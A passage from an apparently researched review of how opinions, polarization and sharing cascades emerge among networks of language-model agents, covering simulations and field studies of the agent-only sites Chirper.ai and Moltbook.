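Two other interventions worked better. Telling agents to be open-minded when they read messages lowered the score by 11.8 percent, and adding a prominent agent that sent neutral messages to everyone lowered it by 8.8 percent. Both effects are modest. If the average agent is 1.5 levels from neutral, a drop of 11.8 percent moves it by less than a fifth of a level. The first result also partly reflects the model following instructions, since an agent told that it has no confirmation bias will probably give milder answers whatever its contacts write.

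The neutral messenger is more informative for deployed agents because it is a committed agent with unusual reach and needs no access to other agents' prompts. In smaller runs with 100 agents, prominent neutral agents reduced polarization by 28 percent, while prominent agents with strong views on both sides increased it.

In a further test on abortion, agents read about an invented study linking open-mindedness to success in life, a method other researchers had used with people. This alone changed the score by about 1 percent, which could be due to chance. It had a significant effect only when the researchers also replaced the agents' contacts with agents who held the opposing view.

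### How human-like the polarization is

The comparison with people rests partly on the final distributions of opinion. The simulated distributions differed from data on American social media by 0.21 on average, while the human datasets differed from one another by 0.45. This test is easy to pass because the human datasets vary so widely, with a neutral share of 3 percent among political blogs and 43 percent on Reddit.

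The agents' exposure to like-minded sources also resembled that of Facebook users. The median agent had 48 percent of its interactions with like-minded sources, and the median user got 50 percent of their content from them. But the Facebook study, by Nyhan and colleagues, found that these sources were common but did not polarize users. In the simulation, contact with more radical members of the same camp did make agents more extreme, so agents apparently respond to like-minded sources differently than people do.

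The prompts may also have encouraged the split. They told agents to persuade others, but most people don't try to convert their friends every time they discuss politics. The update prompt also asked whether the agent had been "persuaded to decide your tendency", which suggests that it should have one. This wording can't fully explain the split, because it fits party allegiance best, and more agents stayed neutral on that issue than on any other.

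The agents report their own opinions, and the researchers' examples show that these reports can contradict what the agents write. One agent reported being neutral but declared strong support for the Democratic Party. If other agents respond to the text, they may be responding to a position that the score does not reflect.

A stricter test would compare changes in opinions and links with data on real users over time. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues also let language models decide what agents think and whom they connect to. According to *Agent-based Modeling*, they validated their method on three real datasets.

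### Varied personalities and other models

Identical agents without personas may not represent a real population well. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations, mostly with 100 agents each, and varied the agents' personalities on five standard traits. The agents posted, replied, followed and unfollowed one another for 30 rounds. Their prompts did not tell them to persuade anyone, and the software collected their opinions privately every five rounds.

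Under these conditions, agents usually converged. In representative runs on gun control, a population of highly agreeable agents ended with a 98–2 split. The exception was a population of highly neurotic agents, which ended at 51–49. The average distance from neutral rose in both populations, so both would count as more polarized by Piao and colleagues' score, which rises whether a population moves to one extreme or splits between two.

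Agents in the agreeable populations also rarely replied to agents with opposing opinions. Only 25 of their 598 replies did so, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline, even though pairs with opposing opinions were only about 17 percent rarer. Populations of agents with very similar personalities had a narrower range of opinions than varied populations but were more segregated. The ranked feed favoured posts by agents with similar opinions, but Bin Tareaf found nearly the same effects without that preference.

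A split may also last simply because agents do not respond to one another. Cau and colleagues started half of their 100 agents at each extreme. The Llama 3.2 3B agents moved toward agreement with the statement under discussion unless they met only like-minded agents. The Gemma 3 4B agents stayed close to 50–50 on every network, even when all their contacts were on the other side. The Gemma agents moved as well once the prompt included the distribution of opinions among an agent's neighbours. With this prompt, a minority of 10 percent grew substantially when all contacts were between agents on opposite sides.

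Other work points toward convergence. *Agent-based Modeling* cites a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted toward consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. Evans (2026) reports in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* that interacting models wrote texts with increasingly similar meanings over 200 to 1,000 rounds, and that none of 13 interventions reliably restored variety. The models in Evans's study wrote open-ended text and did not start in opposed camps, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Piao and colleagues, a group that included Evans. It does raise doubts about whether camps that last 40 rounds would last 1,000.

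Bin Tareaf used small models, as did Cau and colleagues, and GPT-4o was among the most capable models that Piao and colleagues tested, so it is unclear whether current large models would form two camps if they could choose whom to talk to.

### Camps based on meaningless labels

Agents could also divide by choosing whom to trust. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that can all hear one another. The agents are simple learning programs, not language models. Each has a yes-or-no opinion on each of a set of issues and keeps an estimate of how much it distrusts each other agent. At each step, a random agent states its opinion on one issue, and another agent updates its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

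The update depends on how well the message fits what the listener already thinks:

Z = a + d − 2ad

Here a is near 1 if the listener firmly agrees with the message and near 0 if it firmly disagrees, and d is near 1 if the listener distrusts the speaker and near 0 if it trusts the speaker. Agreement with a trusted speaker (a = 0.9, d = 0.1) gives Z = 0.82, a good fit. Agreement with a distrusted speaker (a = d = 0.9) gives Z = 0.18, a poor fit. When the fit is poor, the listener mainly changes its opinion or its distrust, whichever it is less certain of. Agreement builds trust, and a message from a distrusted speaker moves the listener's opinion away from the message. These two effects are enough to produce two camps even though partners meet at random.

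The researchers then gave each agent a label, A or B, that carried no information about the issues. Some agents were biased: they perceived more agreement than there was with speakers who shared their label, and less with the others. A mild disagreement within the group could then register as agreement and build trust. The outcome depended on the strength of this bias and on how many agents had it:

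- Two camps formed on opinions, with no relation to the labels.
- Both trust and opinions followed the labels.
- Trust followed the labels whatever the agents' opinions were.
- When biased agents favoured the other group, trust and opinions formed a tangle of conflicting ties without stable camps.

In the second and third cases, a preference that carries no information about the issues organizes the whole population. Caticha and colleagues call this emergent discrimination. Testing agents one at a time could detect the bias but would not show which of the four outcomes it leads to.

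They used a language model only to test the update rule. In 550 trials with invented evidence, the model's opinion moved in the predicted direction 94.7 percent of the time, and in 712 trials on trust the figure was 86 percent. Neither set of trials included group labels. It is also uncertain whether agents move away from speakers they distrust in practice, since most of El and colleagues' small models showed no clear sign of this on political questions.

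## Agents that decide whether to share a post: cascades on networks

On social media, opinions spread largely through posts that users share with their followers. How far a post spreads depends on a long chain of decisions about whether to share it. Baumann and Starnini (2026, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*) simulated such chains with 1,000 agents to test whether answers from a single agent, questioned alone, are enough to predict how far a post will spread.

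The agents were connected in three kinds of network. Two were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with an average of five. In the third, about 70 percent of agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155. All agents ran Mistral 7B, a small open model. The four posts read "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

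Each simulation followed one post and began with some randomly chosen agents, called seeds, having already shared it. The software asked each of the other agents to decide only after at least one of its contacts had shared the post. The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. It then gave the post and how many of the accounts the agent followed supported it, such as 3 out of 8, and asked whether the agent supported the post enough to reshare it. If the agent answered no, the software asked again whenever another contact shared. Agents did not remember their earlier answers and could not take back a share.

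### The chance of sharing

The response curve here has two inputs:

f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares when asked once, if m of its k contacts have shared

Baumann and Starnini measured how often the model answered yes by giving it the same prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k. They tested 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

For all four posts, agents almost never shared when only a small fraction of their contacts had shared, and almost always did when all of them had. The agents were therefore responding to their contacts, which agents do not always do. In a test in *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 12 agents could vote, one after another, on a comment about longer library hours. All 12 upvoted it, whether its starting score was −1, 0 or +1.

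Many threshold models assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have acted. These agents did not. With 2 of 10 contacts sharing, the chance was at most 1 percent. With 20 of 100, it was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. The number of sharers alone doesn't determine the response either, as the points at which agents became more likely than not to share show:

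| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Baumann and Starnini connect this with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that the majority force weakens in larger groups. But a weaker majority force only flattens the response curve, whereas here the curve's midpoint shifts, the point at which an agent is equally likely to choose either option. Other models may also respond quite differently. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while a dissenting minority was enough for GPT-4o mini.

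### When one sharing contact is enough

The probability of sharing varied most across the four posts among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent shared it too was 0.82 for the gun-rights post and at most 0.23 for the others.

On a sparse network, this difference determines whether a few seeds can start a large cascade. A condition that Duncan Watts published in 2002 makes this precise. Let R be the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces through contacts who need to see only one other agent share:

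R = Σₖ qₖ(k − 1)f(1, k)

Here qₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. That agent shares with probability f(1, k), and if it does, it exposes its other k − 1 contacts. If R is above 1, even a very small seed can set off a cascade through much of the network, as in an epidemic.

On the random network with an average of two contacts per agent, q₂ and q₃ are both about 0.27. For the gun-rights post, f(1, 2) is 1.00, so agents with two contacts add 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27 to R. Agents with three contacts add 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44, and the rest bring the total to 0.79. For the other posts, R is between 0.03 and 0.33.

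Since 0.79 is below 1, the chain from a single sharer usually dies out after a few agents. With more seeds, some agents see a second contact share and have another chance to share the post themselves. When about 1.6 percent of agents were seeds, these extra chances were enough to make the cascade jump to about 73 percent of agents. That is nearly the maximum, because only about 80 percent of agents in such a sparse random network belong to its main connected part. The reach of the other three posts on this network grew gradually with the number of seeds.

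The next table gives the seed that each post needs to reach half of the agents, as calculated from the measured curves:

| Post | Random, two contacts | Random, five contacts | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Police defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration stopped | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

More contacts generally helped a post spread, but the gun-rights post needed a larger seed on the denser random network, where one sharing contact is a smaller part of what an agent sees. Replacing "limited" with "stopped" in the migration post roughly doubled the seed it needed. The same agents spread demands from opposite political sides, so a large cascade is poor evidence of the model's own leanings.

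### From one agent to a whole network

An agent may have to decide several times as more of its contacts share, so the chance that it has shared by the end is higher than its chance at any single decision. If m contacts have shared by then, it is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)][1 − f(2, k)] … [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent's chance of sharing is 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.3 when two have and 0.5 when three have, the probability that it has shared after the third contact's share is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

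Baumann and Starnini repeated the simulations with random draws from the measured curve F in place of live queries, then put F into a mean-field theory that accounts for how many contacts each agent has. Both methods closely matched the simulations with live queries. On the denser random network, for instance, the live agents needed seeds of 5.9 to 20.6 percent, depending on the post, and the theory predicted 5.8 to 21.1 percent. The police post spread slightly earlier than predicted.

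This agreement is not very surprising, because the agents knew only the post, m and k, and the curve covered all three. The more useful result is that the prediction was far off on the network with hubs when the researchers left k out and gave every agent the same curve, averaged over all values of k that occurred in the network. Each value of k counted equally in that average, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94 percent of it, although they made up only 11 percent of the population. Their curves rise early, so the average predicted that a seed of 1 percent or less would start a cascade through most of the network.

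On the sparse random network, averaging had the opposite effect for the gun-rights post. When a third of an agent's contacts had shared the post, averaging gave the agent a 0.45 chance of sharing it instead of 0.82, so it missed the jump entirely.

Weighting every value of k equally is crude, and better weights reduced the error. Across all posts and networks, the mean error in final cascade size was 14 percentage points with equal weights, 9 points with weights proportional to the number of agents that had each value of k, and 7.6 points with weights that reflected how often a cascade reaches such agents. The error disappears only if all agents have the same number of contacts.

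A curve measured in one large group did even worse. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for 155 contacts to every agent. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared, every post reached at least half of the network from the smallest seed, 0.5 percent. When they matched agents by the number of such contacts, no post spread much beyond its seeds. So response curves from groups where every agent sees all the others, like those of De Marzo and colleagues, may not apply to agents that see only a few accounts.

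The problem is smaller for the naming game on networks, where an agent never learns how many neighbours it has. Hubs, the agents with many neighbours, differ mostly in that they play more often. Passaro and colleagues found that hubs reached a given rate of matching words only slightly earlier than agents with few neighbours, although hubs had typically played about eight times as many games by then.

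At 200 queries per combination, measuring the full curve for an account with 10,000 contacts would take about two million queries, and that covers only one value of k. Researchers could measure some combinations and estimate the rest, but nobody has established that the curves are regular enough for this.

The instruction to maximize engagement also limits the results, since it gives agents a reason to share whatever is already popular. Baumann and Starnini did not test how much of the response would remain without that instruction, or whether rewording a post would change its curve. They used only one model. Deployed agents may remember earlier posts, have different instructions and read what their contacts wrote about a post, so m and k would not be enough to predict their decisions. The way a site displays support could matter too, because an agent that sees only the number of sharers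 cannot respond to the fraction.

### Plausible claims and clustered contacts

Whether an agent accepts a claim may also depend on how well the claim fits what the agent already believes. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, call this fit "coherence". They tested its effect in two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, using claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, which the models could not have learned in training. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim, and the agent had to adopt or decline it.

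Agents needed more support from peers before they accepted a less plausible temperature. Qwen agents adopted a plausible claim once three peers described as professional meteorologists had accepted it, but needed more than nine if the peers were known for spreading rumours. Background information could also make the same claim more or less believable. For example, agents needed much more support to accept a forecast of 22 °C after the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap.

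Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that plausibility, source and personality act through a single dimension, coherence. Their main evidence is that one statistical component accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how many peers an agent needed. The same pattern would appear if the three influences were unrelated and their effects added up, so it doesn't confirm their explanation. The S-shaped response also comes partly from the standard persona, which "tends to accept" a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false.

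The researchers then connected 30 agents in either a clustered network, where an agent's contacts were often connected to one another, or a network with random links. They set the temperature in the claim to 36 °C, which agents did not almost all accept or almost all reject, and ran each network 100 times. On average, the claim reached 67 percent of agents in the clustered network and 43 percent in the random one. Clustering also increased spread with Mistral agents and with claims about commuting times. The theory of complex contagion predicts this effect.

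However, the simulation converted the fraction of an agent's contacts that believed the claim into a number out of ten, so 3 of 6 contacts became 5 of 10. This assumes that only the fraction matters, which was false for Baumann and Starnini's agents. The effect of clustering might be larger or smaller if agents saw the actual counts.

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 16 agents and eight models, five times per model, and did not find a consistent advantage for clustered networks. The clustered network produced more adoption in 10 of the 40 runs, less in 16, and the same amount in 14. In one run, half of the agents in each network that heard about the new behaviour adopted it. But in the clustered network, only 8 of the 14 agents that had not started as adopters heard about it, because the agents linking the first cluster to the rest declined to adopt it.

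These results can be compatible, because clustering helps a post spread only if one sharing contact is rarely enough to make an agent share it and several usually are. In Baumann and Starnini's measurements, when one of an agent's two contacts had shared the post, the agent always shared the gun-rights post but shared the call to stop migration only 4 percent of the time. Clustering would probably help the migration post more than the gun-rights post, even with the same agents and model.

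### Roles, specialist models and network structure

The agents in these cascades were copies of one model. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) used a simulation called *CoevolveSim*, which they first presented in July 2026, to compare the effect of giving copies different roles with the effect of using different models. In each run, 48 agents judged a medical statement, such as a claim that a certain drug is used to treat asthma, as correct, incorrect or neither. Over ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its contacts had given each answer, along with the contacts' roles, such as chemist or physician. The researchers ran 2,560 simulations, on random networks and on more clustered ones.

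They measured consensus as the share of agents that gave the most common answer:

| Agents | Consensus at the start | Consensus after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One general model, same role | 100% | 99% |
| One general model, different roles | 93% | 97% |
| Mostly specialist models, random roles | 70% | 88% |
| Mostly specialist models, matching roles | 72% | 86% |

The specialists were 14 versions of Llama 3 with further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics. They disagreed much more at first, but seeing a summary of their contacts' answers brought their own answers closer together. Agents had no memory, and the software read their answers directly from the model's probabilities, so only this summary could change their answers.

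Giving copies of the general model different roles made them change their answers more often, but they frequently changed back. The effect on consensus was not statistically significant, though this test could hardly have detected a large rise because 65 percent of the runs with different roles began in full agreement. Giving a specialist the role that matched its training had no clear effect on consensus either.

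Network structure made little difference. With specialist models and random roles, consensus rose by 19 percentage points on random networks and 17 on clustered ones. Savcisens and colleagues could also predict consensus slightly better from the whole population's answers than from the answers of each agent's contacts. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the cascade results, because in most of their random networks an agent was connected to about a quarter or more of the others, so its contacts were a fair sample of the population. An agent that follows three of 1,000 accounts has no such sample, and its decision can depend on a single contact.

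## Social networks populated by agents: Chirper.ai and Moltbook

Chirper.ai and Moltbook are public websites where thousands of AI agents have posted and replied to one another for months. Chirper.ai, which resembles X, opened in April 2023, and Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, opened in January 2026. People create the agents and can watch them, but only agents are allowed to post. Unlike in a simulation, researchers do not control what the agents remember, what they read or which instructions they follow. This makes the sites the closest thing to a field test of unplanned opinion shifts, although researchers see only what the agents publish.

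### Owners, instructions and inactive accounts

To create an agent on Chirper.ai, a person writes a short description of a character, known as its backstory. The platform's own language model then runs the account. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), this model was ChatGPT at first. The software repeatedly gives the model the agent's backstory and past actions and prompts it to choose the next action. The agent can post, reply, like posts, follow or unfollow accounts, look up trending posts or search the web.

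Owners have more control on Moltbook. They bring their own agents, which run on the OpenClaw software framework, use various language models and follow instructions their owners write. The agents read a feed that can rank posts by votes. They post, comment, vote and join topical communities called submolts. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) notes that they can also follow one another and exchange private messages. Meta acquired the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

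Far fewer agents take part in these networks than are registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only 184,909 of them, about 12 percent, posted or commented during that period. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. The gap is similar on Chirper.ai, where *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) started with about 70,000 accounts and analyzed the roughly 20,000 that were active and wrote in English.

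It is also uncertain how independent the Moltbook agents are. The security firm Wiz, whose investigation De Marzo and his co-authors cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

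### Growing similarity on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 Chirper.ai agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts. If eᵢ is the average for agent i, the similarity of two agents is the cosine of the angle between their averages:

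sim(i, j) = (eᵢ · eⱼ)/(‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

The value is 1 if both averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

By this measure, agents in the same cluster of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different clusters. In monthly snapshots, agents were 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to accounts they did not follow. The second figure is a ratio of similarities, not of chances of following, although Hashemi and Macy describe it as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents. They take it as evidence that agents already resembled each other when they connected, but an agent's average, as they define it, may include posts made after the connection.

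A test for social influence compared neighbours that had been connected for different lengths of time. Similarity between neighbours rose about sixfold over a year of connection. It also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so backstories cannot account for the increase. Over the same period, agents' posts came to resemble their own backstories less.

Both trends are consistent with social influence, but Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive rather than causal. All agents may have grown more alike, whether or not they followed each other. A comparison with pairs that never connected would test this, but Hashemi and Macy instead compared agents with and without backstories. A change common to all agents is plausible because Chirper.ai switched between versions of its underlying model around July 2023, and software in Hashemi and Macy's tests recognised the posts as machine-written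 more easily over time. Agents that reread their own posts could also drift from their backstories without outside influence, much as agents in Jang and colleagues' debates changed sides while seeing only their own contributions.

Fadaei and colleagues separated the two explanations more carefully, using gendered language as their example. GPT-4o mini scored each agent's posts every week from 0 (most masculine wording) to 100 (most feminine). The researchers then estimated

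xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t−1) = φxᵢ(t−1) + γx̄ᵢ(t−1) + αᵢ + τ(t) + error

where xᵢ is the standardized score of agent i and x̄ᵢ is the average score of the accounts it follows. The term αᵢ allows for the agent's usual style, and τ(t) for anything that affects all agents in the same week, such as a new model. The number φ measures the tendency to return to one's usual style. What remains is γ, the pull of the accounts an agent follows.

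A separate model predicted which new links would form. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score between two accounts reduced the odds of a new link by 17.5 percent. The preference for similar accounts then disappeared, and for a while agents slightly preferred accounts that differed from them. The influence of followed accounts was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48. A second estimate, designed to correct for similar agents' tendency to connect, was consistent with this. Agents may therefore have chosen similar neighbours first and adapted to them later, a sequence researchers have also found among people.

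Some doubt remains because Chirper.ai ran several model variants at once. A change to one variant would affect only some agents, so τ(t) would not fully capture it. If those agents tended to follow one another, the change would look like influence.

The average score of the whole population also showed no systematic drift over the year, which is consistent with neighbours influencing each other. Under DeGroot's averaging rule, agents that influence each other equally move closer together while their average stays the same. Evidence of influence between neighbours therefore does not by itself show that the population's average has shifted.

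### Political leaning on Chirper.ai

To measure political leaning, Hashemi and Macy searched for 253 political terms and found 168,591 posts. They had GPT-4o mini label each post three times, once each from a liberal, a conservative and a moderate viewpoint, and used the majority label. This classified 42,627 posts as liberal, 16,548 as conservative, 7,106 as moderate and the rest as unrelated to politics. Liberal-leaning agents outnumbered conservative-leaning ones by 7,185 to 943.

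For the follow network, they kept 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, of which 310 were conservative. They compared this network with published figures for people:

| Measure | Chirper.ai | People |
|---|---|---|
| Links between the camps, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Links within the camps, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Assortativity (0 = no preference for one's own side, 1 = complete separation) | 0.13 | 0.58 |
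| Polarization score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

The measures conflict on how separated liberal and conservative agents were. If agents followed one another regardless of politics, about 26 percent of links would join a liberal and a conservative. A ratio of 0.34 means the actual share was about 9 percent, which suggests strong separation, but the low assortativity suggests very little. The two measures may differ because conservative agents had few links of any kind. The polarization score may be high partly because the selection of agents removed those near the middle.

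More importantly, these figures describe the year as a whole and do not show whether any agent changed its politics. Language models often give liberal-leaning answers without any interaction, so a built-in leaning could produce the liberal majority by itself. When predicting an agent's leaning, a model given only the agent's backstory scored 64 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure. Adding the neighbours' posts and leanings raised the score to 69, but this information would help whether agents had influenced one another or had simply chosen neighbours similar to themselves.

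Agents also seemed divided over humans. Hashemi and Macy scored each agent's posts about humans as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the agents' averages clustered at the two extremes. This method exaggerates the division, since an agent whose only post about humans is positive or negative lands at an extreme. The hashtag #KillAllHumans attracted attention but reached only 91 agents, while #AIRights reached 1,833. The agent that started #AIRights had 71 followers, and the one that started #KillAllHumans had nine. Starting with a better-connected agent may have helped #AIRights spread, as good connections helped committed agents in the naming game, but two hashtags are too few to tell.

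### Human-like activity on Moltbook

Much of the research on Moltbook concerns activity, not opinions. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that most posts receive few comments and a few receive enormous numbers, as on Reddit. The rate of new comments is roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, much as on Twitter, so a ten-hour-old post gains comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Upvotes on Reddit grow in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grow as that number to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes.

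These regularities depend on which posts agents see and when, and none of them requires an agent to change its opinions. A feed that favours new and popular posts could produce similar curves even if every agent's opinions were fixed.

The agents also had few back-and-forth exchanges. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,335 agents during the site's first month and found that about 66 percent of posts received no comments and only 2.9 percent of pairs commented on each other. De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat deeper threads in discussions with at least 25 comments, but the longest chain of replies in these discussions typically had only three levels. Agents may read arguments without answering them, but neither dataset records what they read.

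In Moltbook data up to 8 February 2026, the ten most active commenters wrote more than 40 percent of all comments. An agent that judged majority opinion by the comments it saw could therefore mistake the views of ten accounts for those of the whole site. According to De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' response curve, a minority could prevail under these conditions, but nobody has tested whether this happened on Moltbook.

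Large numbers of agents can also act together without a measurable change of opinion. On 9 February, 96 percent of Moltbook posts, more than 356,000, were commands for trading a token called mbc-20. The posts don't show how many of those agents were copying others and how many were following their owners' instructions.

### Tests of whether agents adapt

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked directly whether taking part in Moltbook changes agents. They used embeddings of posts from the launch to 8 February:

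| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do posts grow more alike? | Similarity of each post to the ten closest posts of the same day | Rose for about three days, then levelled off |
| Do agents move toward the site's average? | Similarity to that average in the first and second halves of an agent's posts | Moves toward and away from it balanced out |
| Do agents follow votes? | Movement toward their own popular posts and away from unpopular ones | About the same as with shuffled votes |
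| Do agents take up what they comment on? | Similarity to the other agent's post, before and after commenting | About the same as for random posts |
| Does influence last? | Daily ranking of agents by the comments they receive | The leading agents kept changing |

The test of votes works as follows. Take ten consecutive posts by one agent, find the average embeddings of the most and least popular 30 percent, and measure how far the agent's posts are from each average, now and in its next ten posts. Then

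net progress = (change in distance to unpopular posts) − (change in distance to popular posts)

If the distance to the unpopular posts rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and the distance to the popular ones falls from 0.40 to 0.35, net progress is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The actual values of net progress centred on zero.

To test for consensus, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Thirty of them (67 percent) received no comments, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts, and those recommendations differed. The lack of comments is little evidence against consensus, because Feng and colleagues found that Moltbook posts in general go unanswered at almost the same rate. The differing answers are better evidence that agents had no shared leaders, but they come from very few posts.

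Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents interact without influencing one another. Their evidence does not fully support this for opinions, because the data cover less than two weeks. Embeddings also mostly capture what a text is about, so an agent's embedding might barely change if it went from supporting a policy to opposing it. Feng and colleagues and the two later Moltbook studies discussed below used the same embedding model, so their results share this weakness.

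Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook agents as having memory, but Li, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* that the agents don't appear to have an explicit memory of their own past. If an agent's software doesn't include a thread in later prompts, the thread can't affect later posts, however persuasive it was. The negative result would then be due to the software, not to the model's resistance to persuasion.

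Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post, especially agents with high overall scores. This appears to contradict the finding on votes, but the two studies measured different things, since an agent can post more often without changing what it writes about. Votes also may not have caused the increase. If early posts attracted more votes because they had less competition, an agent's most popular post would tend to come early, and most of its posts would follow it even if the agent ignored votes.

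Feng and colleagues also found that agents often wrote about subjects unrelated to their public descriptions. Only 5.8 percent of posts closely matched the posting agent's description, compared with 5 percent expected from random pairings. During an agent's first week, the average match score fell from 0.509 to 0.476. This could be a sign of influence, but owners' private instructions may differ from the public descriptions, and replying to other agents naturally leads to new subjects.

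### Communities that change without persuasion

A community can also change because agents join and leave. Li, Han and colleagues followed 42 submolts for 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight, while the site as a whole became more varied. Agents active in at least ten of the weeks did not become significantly more alike in any of the 12 converging submolts.

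New members, in contrast, resembled their community from the start. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to their own community's posts and 0.34 to those of another community chosen at random. Agents whose posts were close to their community's average also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities become more uniform by attracting and keeping similar agents, not by changing them.

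Such sorting could shift opinion on a site even if no agent changed its mind. Suppose 50 agents support a proposal and 50 oppose it, and each month 10 percent of the supporters and 30 percent of the opponents leave. After three months, about 36 supporters and 17 opponents remain, so support has risen from 50 to 68 percent. If the opponents leave because of how others respond to their posts, the shift is emergent. The classical models in this report would not capture it because their populations are fixed.

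However, the evidence against adaptation has a gap, because an agent may read a community's posts before writing its first one. Language models readily pick up the style and subject of whatever is in the prompt, so those posts could immediately make a newcomer similar to the community. Li, Han and colleagues tested whether agents' public descriptions explained the similarity, but these accounted for only 5.6 percent of the variation. The rest could come from owners' hidden instructions or from what the agent had just read.

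The measure itself also produces part of the link between fitting in and staying active. It compares each post with the average of all other posts in the community that week, including those by the same agent. An agent that posts a lot pulls that average toward its own posts and so appears to conform.

Votes may reinforce the sorting, but probably not by much. Posts closer to the community's average received higher scores, though a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with only about a 3 percent increase in the score plus one.

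### Telling influence from similarity

Suppose two agents follow each other and both begin to criticise the same company in March. One may have persuaded the other. They may also have the same owner, who rewrote both sets of instructions, run the same model, which the developer updated, or have read the same news. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally cannot separate influence from homophily. A hidden trait can lead two agents to connect and also determine how both later change. Knowing which agent changed first doesn't show that it influenced the other, because the same trait may take effect at different times.

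The problem is worse for agents than for people in one respect, because a single owner or developer can change thousands of agents at once, and copies of one model tend to answer alike even without such a change.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know which model and instructions each agent used, when these changed, and which accounts shared an owner. They would also need a record of everything in each agent's prompt, since an agent can be influenced only by text it receives. To measure opinions, they would have to ask each agent the same question repeatedly rather than rely on whatever it happened to write about. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) also calls for statistical controls for each agent's usual behaviour and simulations that vary prompts, models, memory and the rules of interaction.

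The best evidence would come from an experiment on the site itself. The operator could hide a set of posts from a random half of 10,000 agents and later ask all of them the same yes-or-no question. Chance would typically cause a difference of about one percentage point between the halves, so an effect of three points would stand out. Agents in the two halves would still read one another's posts, which could spread the effect to both and make it look smaller. Assigning whole communities to one condition would reduce this problem but require more agents. Unlike people, agents can also be copied with their instructions and memory, so researchers could leave one copy on the site and keep the other away from it.

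In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) repeatedly sampled up to 750 recent Moltbook posts during April and May, following a plan fixed in advance. The average content lost much of its resemblance to earlier samples within several hours, though a weaker resemblance lasted longer. Several apparent patterns disappeared when she applied controls. Her method can detect changes in the site's content but not their cause, because nobody controlled the agents' prompts or what they read.

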